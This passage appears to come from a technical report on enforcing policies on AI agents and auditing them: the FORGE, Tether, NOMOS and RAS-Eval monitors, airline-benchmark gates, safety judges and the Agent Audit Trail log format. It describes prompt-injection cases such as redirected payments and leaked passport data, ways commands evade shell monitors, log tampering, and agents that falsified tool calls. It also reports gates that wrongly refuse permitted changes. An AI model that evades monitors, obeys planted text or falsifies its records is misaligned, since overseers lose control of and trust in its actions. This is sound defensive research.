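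*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) makes a version of this rule precise by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. Roughly, an attacker may cause only behaviour that some untrusted input could also have caused in the reference agent. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If text in the invoice gets the agent to make a second payment, the agent fails the test, because no invoice would make the reference agent pay twice. But the agent passes if the text gets it to pay Mallory instead of Bob, because the reference agent would also pay Mallory if the invoice's payee field named her.

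A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that concerns only one run. The FIDES policy, for example, refuses consequential calls after the agent has read untrusted content, whether or not the content affected those calls. The AgentDojo results show how much such a rule can reduce the agent's ability to complete tasks.

CaMeL, an earlier design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data, so planted text can't add a step. In Dongol's example, a fixed plan rules out the second payment but doesn't by itself protect the payee's name, which the agent has to take from the invoice. Fixed plans also work poorly for some tasks. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, no one can write the full plan before the agent has read the email. FORGE lets the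 agent choose its next step after reading and checks that step when the agent proposes it.

### When the call is a shell command

History helps only if the gateway knows what each call did. A typed tool such as `copy_file` names its source and destination in separate arguments. Coding agents usually also have a shell tool, which accepts any command as a piece of text. Sistla and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three commands:

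```
curl --json @scratch/report.txt https://api.github.com
cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt
curl --json @scratch/report.txt https://api.github.com
```

The first command uploads a harmless report. The second replaces the report's contents with a confidential inventory. The third repeats the first, but now uploads the inventory. A policy that checks only the current command has to treat both uploads alike.

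The researchers then wrote a rule for this case in Dogwood, Amazon Web Services' policy language for agents, which can refer to earlier events. With typed file tools, the rule forbids uploading any file that the agent has copied from the inventory and not rewritten since. It separates the two uploads correctly if the copy happened within Dogwood's default 24-hour window. With a general shell tool, the log contains only command strings, so the rule has to match the exact text of the `cp` command. It misses `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt`, which copies the same data. A broader rule that refused every upload after any mention of the inventory would block harmless uploads and still miss a script that opened the inventory without naming it on the command line.

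Even the typed rule covers only one copy. Dogwood has no recursion, so the operator needs another rule for each additional copy in the chain, such as when the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then to the report. FORGE's Datalog could follow the whole chain with the two `Depends` rules, but only if the graph contains each copy as a separate event with a source and a destination.

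FORGE has the same difficulty with shells. In a demonstration with the coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor, it blocks the agent from publishing code until security scanners have passed every recent edit. It detects an attempt to publish by looking for the words `git push` in the command. As Palumbo and colleagues describe it, this check would miss `git -C service push`, where the two words are not adjacent, and a script that runs the push. They write that prompt injection cannot bypass the gate because no model judges the content, but an injection could do so by persuading the agent to use either form.

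Tether addresses this by running each command before deciding whether to allow it. The command runs on a disposable layer over the file system, while Tether traces the command's requests to the operating system and holds its outgoing network traffic. From the trace, Tether identifies which files the command read, copied or uploaded. Every file has a secrecy label, and a copy takes the label of its source. In the example, `cp` makes the report sensitive, so Tether refuses the second upload after allowing the first, and the same rule works after any number of copies. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

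This also gives better evidence about denied calls. An operator who keeps Tether's trace can see which files the command opened, what it changed on the disposable layer and where it tried to send data, but not how the remote server would have responded.

The inference is deliberately cautious. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them, even when it did not. Searching the whole disk with `grep -r` therefore counts as reading every secret file on it.

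Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Seventeen of these false alarms came from broad reads such as `grep` searches. The model reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5, blocked 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy as text, it blocked 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs.

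The perfect score covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether can model. According to the paper, 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require an understanding of content, for example to notice malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. No formal monitor can handle those runs. The researchers also tested drafts of their policy on the benchmarks' own runs and revised them until they no longer blocked too much harmless work, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher on tasks not used in this process.

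### Mediation, labels and intent

FORGE guarantees that no action forbidden by the policy will run. This depends first on complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through FORGE's checks. FORGE checks only calls made through the functions it wraps, so code that opens a network connection at a lower level escapes it. In the AgentDojo test, the few attacks that still took effect did so through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. Tether's tracing covers more routes, but when the researchers set an agent to attack an early version, 40% of the agent's attempts succeeded. One flaw was that Tether did not track hard links, which give one file a second name. After three rounds of fixes, no attack succeeded in the ten tasks they used.

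The labels also have to be right. If nobody lists `hr/salaries.csv` as confidential, the salary policy allows the email to the caterer and the record contains nothing unusual. Some labels are hard to assign from a list. In another FORGE demonstration, a manager's assistant asks an employee's personal assistant when the employee is free, and the first draft of the answer mentions his medical appointments. A Datalog rule calls a language model to check the draft, the model finds the private details, and FORGE sends the draft back. The second draft gives only times. But the model may miss a private detail, and Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that each such failure is a breach of privacy. In their paper, "deterministic" describes how FORGE gets from facts to a verdict, not how a model supplies those facts.

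Finally, the policy has to express what its authors meant. The written rules for the customer-service agents permit only one tool call at a time, but the researchers left this rule out of their Datalog version. With FORGE running, agents made several calls at once in 34.0% of the airline turns that used tools, almost the same as the 34.5% without it. FORGE had no rule against this, so it could not report the violations. The airline policy also requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but it accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, so a customer's "yes" about one reservation would satisfy the rule for another.

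Tether offers a partial check on a policy's meaning. Operators can state an outcome that must never occur and try to prove, in the proof system Lean 4, that the policy prevents it in runs of any length. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such statements about their 24 rules, including that secret data never leaves the local network. This helps because a short statement about outcomes is easier to get right than two dozen interacting rules. But the proof relies on the actions that the tracer reports, so it would have succeeded even while Tether was still missing hard links.

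## Airline customer-service tests: whether an allowed call is a safe one

In the FORGE tests, the Datalog rules omitted the ban on simultaneous calls, so the gateway allowed calls that the written policy forbade. Other researchers have studied such gaps on the same benchmark, τ²-Bench. Its airline tasks suit this research because the policy is a plain-English document, and researchers can check what the agent claims to have done against the airline's database.

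The agent at the airline's service desk can look up customers and reservations, and it has six tools that change the database. These book or cancel a reservation, change its flights, passengers or baggage, and send a travel certificate. The agent's instructions contain the policy. Before any change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes". Customers may add checked bags but not remove them. They may cancel a reservation in which no flight has departed if they booked it within the past 24 hours, the airline has cancelled the flight, it is a business ticket, or insurance covers the reason. The benchmark scores each of the 50 tasks on the final state of the database.

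The tools enforce very little of this policy. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that the reservation exists and then marks it as cancelled, whatever the fare rules. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) use the term "silent policy violation" for a call that the policy forbids but the tool accepts without an error. In their tests of an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. The retail tools in the same benchmark are stricter. They reject attempts to cancel an order that is no longer pending, so the agent finds out about its mistake.

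### Four hand-written gates

Reddy and colleagues put four checks, which they call gates, in front of the airline tools. Each gate is a short function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, then returns allow or reject without using a model. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

The researchers then compared the rejected calls with the benchmark's reference solutions. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution did not include that call.

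| Gate | What it rejects | Rejections | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling an ineligible reservation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | Removing bags or charging wrongly for them | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

With the gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. In a second experiment with 750 runs per condition, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26.0% of the tasks on all five attempts with the gates, up from 8.0% without them.

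Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. Success on those tasks rose by 19.2 percentage points, which accounts for about 10 points of the 12.4-point overall gain (26/50 × 19.2). On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

The cancellation gate was most useful in a task where the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate takes the booking time from the database, not the conversation. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

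The paper credits the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement on weak evidence. When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five, success fell by only 2 points without the cancellation gate and rose when any of the others was removed.

A correct rejection doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In another task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, retail gates made no clear difference. One of those gates had a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

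GPT-5.2, a stronger model, still triggered the gates in 43 of 250 runs. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates, but the researchers did not repeat this test, and the true gain could be close to zero. They also wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, and they did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would work as well.

If a gate crashes during the experiment, the call goes ahead, so an allowed call may be one that the gate never finished checking. The experiment's software logs the crash, and an investigator would need to see that record. The researchers also had to delete rejected calls from the history before scoring, because the benchmark replays the recorded calls on a fresh database, where a rejected cancellation would have gone through. Anyone who reconstructs events from a log that mixes attempted and executed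 actions could also mistake a rejected call for an executed one.

### Rules compiled from the policy document

Someone has to write and maintain each of these gates. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that produces the rules from the policy document instead. For each clause, a language model proposes rules by choosing a condition from a fixed list and naming the tools that the condition should block. The compiler requests proposals five times, checks each one with ordinary code and keeps those that win a majority.

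The checks matter because a gate enforces a bad rule exactly as written. The retail policy tells agents to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed to identify the customer, until the agent had done so. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule. For the airline, it repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposals and produced 10 rules. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a similar set of proposals, they got 14 rules, 8 of which could not work.

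The researchers measured compliance by checking the logs against a separate set of 16 hand-written rules. Without NOMOS, an agent running on the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B broke these rules in 234 of its 353 changes to the database (66.3%). With NOMOS, it broke them in 3 of 116 (2.6%). The agent made about a third as many changes with NOMOS, but its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, a difference that could still be chance.

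As in the FORGE tests, the benchmark's score missed some violations. Of the 98 successful runs without NOMOS, 17 contained at least one change that broke the rules. For example, a change made without the customer's "yes" can still leave the database in the correct state.

Yu and colleagues also compared their gate with a language-model verifier that reads the whole conversation before each change. They rebuilt this verifier from the published description of another system, PolicyGuard.

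| | Compiled gate | Language-model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks solved on all five attempts | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Extra model calls in 250 conversations | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per conversation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |

Neither difference in success is statistically significant, so the gate's advantage is that it needs less computation. It uses 40 model calls to compile a policy and then takes about 3 microseconds per decision. The verifier's performance also depends heavily on the model it uses. With a locally run model, it solved only 16.0% of the tasks on all five attempts.

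The comparison leaves out the work people must do for each new domain to write the list of conditions and the code that evaluates them. The researchers' company has not released the compiler, so outsiders can inspect the published rules but can't regenerate them.

### Two booking changes

The three forbidden changes that NOMOS allowed in the airline tests all broke the policy's clause on baggage charges. Suppose, for example, that a customer's membership includes two free checked bags. The reservation has one bag, and the customer asks to add another.

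1. The agent looks up the customer and the reservation. No airline rule covers lookups, so the gate allows them.
2. The agent miscalculates and says that the second bag will cost $50. The customer says yes.
3. The agent calls the baggage tool with a total of two bags, one of them paid.
4. The gate applies the two rules that cover this tool. The number of bags has not fallen, and the customer has confirmed, so it allows the call.
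5. The tool updates the reservation and charges $50.

The customer has paid for a bag that should have been free. The trace contains no denials or errors, and each verdict is correct under the gate's rules. To find the mistake, an investigator would have to compare the charge with the customer's membership level.

A rule about charges would fix this only if the rule were correct. Reddy and colleagues tested a hand-written baggage gate that checks charges, and 40 of its 42 rejections were wrong.

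The NOMOS experiments show the opposite error. The airline's policy includes the rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but another clause lets customers with these tickets move to a better cabin on the same flights. One tool handles both kinds of change. The compiler attached the basic-economy rule to the whole tool, so the gate refuses permitted upgrades as well as forbidden flight changes.

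Yu and colleagues found these refusals by applying the compiled rules to recorded runs that had succeeded without a gate. The basic-economy rule would have refused 15 calls in those runs, all of them attempts to change only the cabin. The researchers count four of these as false refusals. A language model that reviewed the calls objected to the other 11 on different grounds, such as how the agent had presented the price.

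The hand-written rules contained the same error. Across all the recorded airline runs, they would have refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules would have refused. Measured against the hand-written rules, the compiled rules therefore have perfect precision, even though both sets misread the policy. Two sets of rules can agree and still be wrong, especially if the people or models that wrote them made the same simplification.

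### Recording what changed between calls

In the baggage example, the evidence of the mistake is still in the database when the conversation ends, but sometimes such evidence has disappeared by then. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should therefore record the state of the environment during the run as well as the calls.

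In their example, an agent edits documents and runs a script called `audit.py`. The script does its stated job but also creates a directory, `/tmp/harness/`, that nobody authorised. A later clean-up step deletes the directory, so the final state of the machine is clean. The log shows only that the agent ran a script with a harmless name.

Their method, RAS-Eval, begins with a precise statement of what must or must not happen. In simplified notation, the rule for this case is:

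`G !exists("/tmp/harness/")`

`G` means "at every step" and `!` means "not". Recording the state of the whole machine after every step would take far too many resources, so RAS-Eval records only the facts that appear in its rules. Here it would check after each step whether the directory exists. It then passes the sequence of true and false values to a model checker, a program that checks whether the formula holds over the whole run.

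Fu and colleagues used 800 attack tasks to test how much this extra evidence matters. They used a later version of the benchmark, which covers models from 2026. The table shows the share of attacks the evaluator counted as successful, overall and for three of the four attack types. A skill is a downloadable package of instructions and code for an agent.

| Evidence available | All attacks | Instructions planted in tool results | Code hidden in a skill | Code hidden in a tool |
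|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and states throughout the run | 93.8% | 90.0% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| Calls and final state | 73.9% | 89.5% | 20.0% | 96.5% |
| Calls only | 47.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

When planted text leads an agent to do something harmful, the agent usually has to make a harmful call, so a log of calls is usually enough to detect it. But hidden code does its damage inside a call that looks ordinary, so a gateway that records only names, arguments and results would miss nearly all of those attacks. Half of the tasks in this benchmark involve hidden code, so an operator who rarely faces it would miss a smaller share of attacks overall.

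### How accurate safety judges are

Instead of writing rules, many evaluators ask a language model whether the agent behaved safely. Fu and colleagues tested how stable these judgements are by changing the text of a log without changing what the agent had done. They added a sentence claiming that the agent had acted securely, added one claiming the opposite, shortened the log, or removed the agent's reasoning. At least one of these changes reversed the judge's security verdict in 25.4% of cases. When the judge was an agent that could inspect the files itself, the figure was 40.9%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation, since the researchers don't report how often the verdict changes when the same unaltered log is judged twice.

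RAS-Eval ignores the wording, so its verdicts never changed, but that consistency doesn't make its rules correct. A language model also drafted the 956 rules that define success on the ordinary tasks, and the researchers had to revise 128 of them, mostly because they were too strict.

Judges can also work one step at a time. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to classify each proposed call as safe or unsafe before it runs. Their training data include groups of runs that are identical up to one decision, where the agent takes an unsafe action in one version, refuses in another, and finds a safe way to continue in a third. They added harmless runs with the same tools so that the model would not learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself. They also distinguish the presence of a threat from unsafe conduct, so an agent that reads a planted instruction and ignores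 it counts as having acted safely.

StepGuard classified 95.7% of steps correctly on a benchmark of prompt injections but only 73.8% on one of openly harmful requests. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 93.9% and 68.8% respectively. Accuracy alone can be misleading because most steps in the first benchmark are safe. Another guard model, Qwen3Guard, scored 71.1% on that benchmark without identifying any unsafe steps.

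Separating the two kinds of error gives a better picture. Zheng and colleagues found that existing judges lean strongly one way or the other:

| Judge | Safe cases classified correctly | Unsafe cases classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 26.5% | 98.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 42.3% | 96.4% |
| TS-Guard | 94.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 98.9% | 22.2% |

An "unsafe" verdict from AgentDoG therefore means much less than one from TS-Guard.

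The researchers also labelled 100 complete runs by hand, based on what actually happened in each. StepGuard agreed with 82% of these labels, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 88%. It judged 76% of the safe runs and 88% of the unsafe ones correctly. TS-Guard and AgentDoG agreed with the labels only slightly more than half the time. The researchers don't say in their description of this test how many people labelled each run or how often those people agreed, so it isn't clear how close to 100% a perfect judge could get.

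Yu and colleagues give some idea of how far careful readings of one policy can differ. They selected 160 database changes from their airline and retail runs, deliberately over-representing violations, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge them. They gave the model only the clauses that the hand-written rules cover, but it agreed with the rules on just 51.6% of the changes, about what chance would produce. They then checked all 77 disagreements against the transcripts.

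- In 30 cases the model had the facts wrong. It decided, for example, that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour limit for cancellation.
- In 43 cases the policy allowed two readings. Most of these turned on whether one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes.
- In three cases the rules had missed a violation.
- One case remained unresolved.

The 43 ambiguous cases matter most when deciding whether to call an action a violation. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the share of the unprotected airline agent's changes that count as forbidden falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, even though the agent's behaviour is the same. Someone has to choose a reading before a rule engine can apply it consistently.

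### What the policy itself permits

An "allow" verdict means that a call broke none of the gate's rules, given the facts the gate had, and a denial means that it broke at least one, but neither measures harm. An agent that cancels a non-refundable ticket at a customer's request breaks the policy and costs the airline some money, but few people would call that dangerous. A call can also cause serious harm while complying with every rule.

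Yu and colleagues found gaps in both the rules and the policy when they tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. Their banking policy allows payments to people who already appear in the account's history, but it forbids any change that the account holder didn't request. The gate checked the second clause crudely, treating every payment to a known recipient as requested. In one task, the user had only asked a question, but planted text got an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B to send $40,000 to a known recipient in four payments, all of which the gate allowed. A better rule could have stopped them, because the policy forbids unrequested payments.

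In one of the travel tasks, no rule that faithfully enforced the policy would have stopped the attack. The user asked the agent to send an email to a particular address, and planted text led the agent to send the user's passport and credit-card numbers there too. The researchers' own policy allowed this because it forbids sending such details only when the user has not named the address.

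## The Agent Audit Trail draft: proving that a record was not altered

The researchers who ran the airline tests could trust their logs because they had produced them. After a real incident, the log usually belongs to the company whose agent is under investigation, and an employee or an intruder may have edited it. AEGIS links its records with hashes to expose such edits, but its published code leaves the verdict out of the hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format in which each hash covers a whole record.

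Sharif, of CyberSecAI, lists several faults in current logs. Vendors use incompatible formats and different names for the same kinds of action. People can edit entries without leaving evidence. Many logs don't reliably link an action to an agent or group the entries of one run. No rule sets when the software must write an entry, so a log written after the fact can pass for evidence that a gateway checked the call first. Sharif also wants the draft's format to satisfy the record-keeping duties in the European Union's AI Act.

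The Agent Audit Trail is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It has no standing as a standard. The latest version, the second, dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif chose the intended status in its header, "Standards Track". The IETF's page for the first version, from March, lists an individual document with no publication stream and no intended status. The second version still has the prefix `draft-sharif`, whereas documents adopted by an IETF working group normally start with `draft-ietf`. A vendor that advertises compliance with the Agent Audit Trail is therefore claiming to follow one company's proposal.

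### What a record contains

Suppose the agent that mails the weekly sales report tries to send it to an outside address, and the policy forbids this. In Sharif's format, the gateway's record could look like this, with invented values and shortened identifiers:

```json
{"record_id": "r-0001", "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:14:07.120Z",
 "agent_id": "urn:agent:report-agent.example.com",
 "agent_version": "2.1.0", "session_id": "s-0417",
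 "action_type": "tool_call",
 "action_detail": {"tool_name": "send_email",
                   "parameters_hash": "5b0e..."},
 "outcome": "denied", "trust_level": "L2",
 "record_phase": "pre_execution",
 "parent_record_id": "r-0000", "prev_hash": "91c7...",
 "recording_component": "urn:gateway:mail.example.com"}
```

Every record must have the first twelve fields. Sharif requires the last field, which identifies the component that wrote the record, whenever that component is not the agent. The trust level, from L0 to L4, describes how thoroughly the system has verified the agent's identity, not how well the agent behaves.

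The record contains a hash of the email's parameters but not the address, because Sharif bans raw inputs and outputs from the log to protect privacy. An operator who wants to keep the raw data has to store it in a separate system. An investigator with only the log can't see where the email was going. With a saved copy of the call, the investigator can hash its parameters and check whether the result matches the hash in the record.

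Hashing also hides less than Sharif claims. In the draft's sample payment, the hash of the parameters begins `d4735e3a265e16ee`, and so does the SHA-256 hash of the character "2". The value is presumably a placeholder, but anyone can check a guess about real parameters by hashing it and comparing the results. Someone who knew the subject line and file name of the sales email could try likely addresses until the hash matched.

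The main addition in the second version is the field `record_phase`, which shows whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. In an entry written before the action, the outcome `success` means only that the gateway authorised the call, while in one written afterwards it means that the call completed. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, Sharif requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, and expects another afterwards.

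However, the phase is self-reported by the recorder. Sharif's sample log includes a sanctions check labelled `pre_execution`, but its entry also records that the check took 145 milliseconds, which could not have been known before it ran. The draft's verification steps would not detect this inconsistency because they test the label only on certain denials and escalations.

Records belong to a session. Each session's opening record should give the agent's enabled tools and a hash of the agent's configuration, and the closing record should give the number of records and a hash that covers the session. If the agent splits its work into parallel paths, each path needs its own session.

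### A chain of three records

Hashes only work for comparison if the same data always produces the same bytes. JSON allows the same record to have different spacing or field order, so Sharif first converts each record to a fixed form with a published method called JCS. The hash of a record R is then

h(R) = SHA-256(JCS(R))

and each record stores the hash of the one before it. A short session with the blocked email would have three records:

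```
R0   session starts            prev_hash = null
R1   send_email, "denied"      prev_hash = h(R0)
R2   session ends              prev_hash = h(R1)
```

An auditor recomputes h(R0) and compares it with the value stored in R1, then does the same for R1 and R2. Now suppose someone changes the outcome in R1 from `denied` to `success`, producing R1′:

```
h(R0)  = value stored in R1′    passes
h(R1′) ≠ value stored in R2     fails
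```

The second comparison fails because R2 still contains h(R1), the hash of the original R1, and finding a different record with the same SHA-256 hash is computationally infeasible. The auditor learns that R1 no longer matches the hash in R2, but not what R1 originally contained.

The chain offers little protection against someone who can rewrite all of it. After changing R1, that person can put h(R1′) into R2 and recalculate the session hash, and the log will pass every comparison. They could also change only the final record, which has no successor, or delete the end of the log. If they delete R2, R0 and R1 still form a valid chain, and the session looks as if the agent crashed before closing it.

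Sharif also deliberately permits one break in the chain. Privacy law can require a company to erase personal data, so an operator may replace a record with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, time and links, together with the hash of the erased original. The auditor's software accepts that hash instead of requiring a match. Someone who wanted to hide the blocked email could do the same to R1. The auditor would see that a record had been removed and could read the stated reason, but the format offers no proof of it. Any signature on the tombstone is from the original record and covers the erased content.

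This construction dates back to at least 1991. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, by Haber and Stornetta, proposed using hashes to link each timestamp certificate to earlier ones, so that even the issuing service could not easily backdate a document.

### Signatures, timestamps and outside checkpoints

A digital signature stops people without the signing key from rewriting the chain undetected. The recorder signs each record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who edits R1 and rebuilds R2 cannot sign the new versions. Signatures are optional in Sharif's format.

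Whoever holds the signing key can still rewrite every record, and the draft is inconsistent about who that should be. For agents at level L2 or above, Sharif recommends that an independent component write the records and sign them with its own key. But under the draft's verification steps, the auditor checks every signature with the agent's public key, so a record correctly signed by a gateway would fail. In AGTP-LOG, a rival draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the log's operator signs every entry so that an agent cannot forge its own trail, although the operator still could.

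Someone who steals the key can also use it to re-sign old records. Schneier and Kelsey addressed this in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Their logging machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it and then erases the old one. Someone who takes over the machine finds only the current key and cannot work out the earlier ones from it. A separate trusted machine keeps the starting key and can check the whole log. The method protects only entries made before the break-in. Sharif's format can record a change of key but does not require one.

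A trusted timestamp guards against backdating. The recorder sends a hash to an outside time-stamping authority, which signs the hash together with the current time. This proves that the hashed data existed by then, but not that the event happened at that time or at all. Sharif's draft doesn't specify which data the authority must stamp, but it can't be the finished record, because that contains the stamp. The draft estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 2 milliseconds for a signature, and recommends sending requests in batches.

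An outside checkpoint makes later changes to earlier records detectable, even if the key holder makes them. Every hash depends on the record before it, so the latest hash depends on the entire history up to that point. If an auditor receives h(R1) at 09:15 and keeps it, the operator can't later change or remove R0 or R1 without producing a mismatch. The auditor stores only 32 bytes and sees the records only if a dispute arises.

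Sharif recommends storing the session hash in a separate system that only accepts additions. The draft also suggests that another party, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, keep a second copy of the log, and that someone compare the two copies hourly or daily. The draft understates the importance of timing, because the session hash exists only once the session closes. If an agent runs for three days, the key holder has three days to rewrite events. Sending the latest hash every few minutes would shorten that period. The auditor also needs to know which sessions took place, since an operator could withhold a whole session.

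### False and missing entries

All of these protections start when the recorder writes the entry. If a mail server reports success without sending anything, the gateway hashes and signs the false report, and every check passes. The checks would also pass if an agent falsified a tool call before the recorder logged it, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident described later.

An intact chain can also be incomplete. Suppose the agent sends two emails and the recorder logs only the second. That entry links to the previous record, so the auditor finds no gap. Sharif's draft requires an error record when a crash prevents logging, but this works only if the recorder reports its own omission.

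Sharif proposes that a component independent of the agent keep the log. An agent that writes its own log could leave things out, while an independent component, Sharif argues, "has no incentive to omit or alter records". This is a reasonable defence against the agent, but not against a company that runs both. In Sharif's sample log, the payment agent and the gateway that records its actions belong to the same fictional company, Acme. A company facing a claim over a mistaken payment may have a strong incentive to change the log.

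Finding omissions requires records from someone other than the operator. For the sales report, an investigator could ask the mail provider for every message sent from the agent's account and look for each one in the audit trail. A message with no matching entry would mean that the trail omitted it or that the message bypassed the gateway. This test works only for actions that leave evidence in a system the operator doesn't control.

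### Whose authority the agent used

The sample record names the reporting agent but not the analyst who asked for the report. Many other logs name the user but not the agent. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* explains how this happens when a person delegates work to an agent, which then acts on that person's authority. The agent often uses an access token issued under the user's identity. If it reads customer data in Salesforce, the log there can look like ordinary access by the user, even if the user was asleep at the time.

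Neither kind of log can distinguish the two parties, because each records only one of them. Sharif's `delegation` record covers only one agent passing work to another. The optional `authorization` field gives the type of credential, such as a bearer token, but not its owner. The format can record a person who overrides the agent, but it has no standard field for the person whose authority the agent is using.

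An existing internet standard for exchanging tokens, RFC 8693, shows how a credential can carry both identities. The main part of such a token for the sales report might read:

```json
{"sub": "analyst@example.com",
 "act": {"sub": "report-agent"},
 "scope": "mail.send"}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the person whose authority applies, `act` identifies the agent using that authority, and `scope` limits what the agent may do. If the gateway verifies the token and copies these values into its record, an investigator can see that the agent sent the email with the analyst's permission to send mail.

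The token still doesn't show that the analyst asked for this particular email, because the permission may be months old. Auth0 recommends recording who started the task, how the agent obtained access, which permission it used and who approved it. It also recommends using one identifier for the run across every system. A separate draft on audit architecture submitted to the IETF also calls for audits to link the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the execution.

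For sensitive actions, the agent can ask for permission each time. In one of Auth0's examples, an agent tries to export a customer list. The user gets a notification on their phone, and the agent receives a token for the export only if the user approves. The log then contains the request and the answer, which is much better evidence of authority than an old grant. Auth0, which sells this service, recommends such approvals only for actions like exporting data or sending money. Too many prompts would bring back the careless approvals that Anthropic measured.

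If several analysts share the login `analyst@example.com`, the company would need other evidence to identify who delegated the work, such as the phone used to approve the request.

### What MCP's current release specifies

MCP, the protocol that carries many of these calls, does not define an audit record. For tracing, its July 2026 release documents three keys that a program can put in a request's metadata: `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. The Model Context Protocol proposal explains that their values follow existing web standards. The most important key, `traceparent`, contains one identifier for the whole trace and another for the step that sent the request. If every program passes these values on, an operator can follow a call from the user's application through the MCP client and server to whatever the server calls next.

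A trace identifier can partly replace the session IDs that the same release removed. It can also link a repeated call to the original. When a connection breaks during a call, the current Model Context Protocol rules have the client resend the call with a new request ID, so a log could show one intended email as two unrelated requests unless both carried the same trace identifier. But MCP doesn't require programs to send the keys, and it doesn't specify what they must record about each step or how to protect those records. The values are also unsigned, so a faulty or hostile program on the route could change them.

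The release also requires HTTP requests to give the method and the tool's name in separate headers, which lets a gateway route traffic without opening the message, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. A gateway that logs only those headers will record that the agent called `send_email`, but not the recipient.

MCP's logging feature is not an audit log. Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server may send the client messages such as "Connection failed" only if the client asked for messages with that particular request, and even then it may send none. The client may keep or discard the messages. They must not contain information that identifies a person, so they can't record on whose authority the agent acted.

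The maintainers deprecated protocol logging in July, although it will remain in the specification for at least a year. The entry on it in Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, part of the documentation for MCP's Python software, reads "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." The maintainers recommend that developers use a program's ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, an open framework for collecting traces and logs.

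In September 2026, the software engineer Kapil Duraphe criticised this approach in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Duraphe credits the release with giving companies central control over which agents can reach which systems. But a company can't learn from access controls alone what an agent did and who authorised it. Duraphe writes that most companies assume they could find this out until they have an incident and go looking.

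Before this article appeared, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers had argued in their proposal to deprecate logging that established tools handle logging better and that each extra feature adds work for everyone who builds a client or server. A post on the site of AAIF, the foundation that hosts MCP, welcomed the change as the protocol "narrowing its responsibilities".

This is a good argument for removing the old feature, since optional messages from a server would have been poor evidence, but it doesn't address Duraphe's objection. OpenTelemetry can transport and store a record of the analyst's authority, but only if developers include it, and two companies may do so in incompatible ways.

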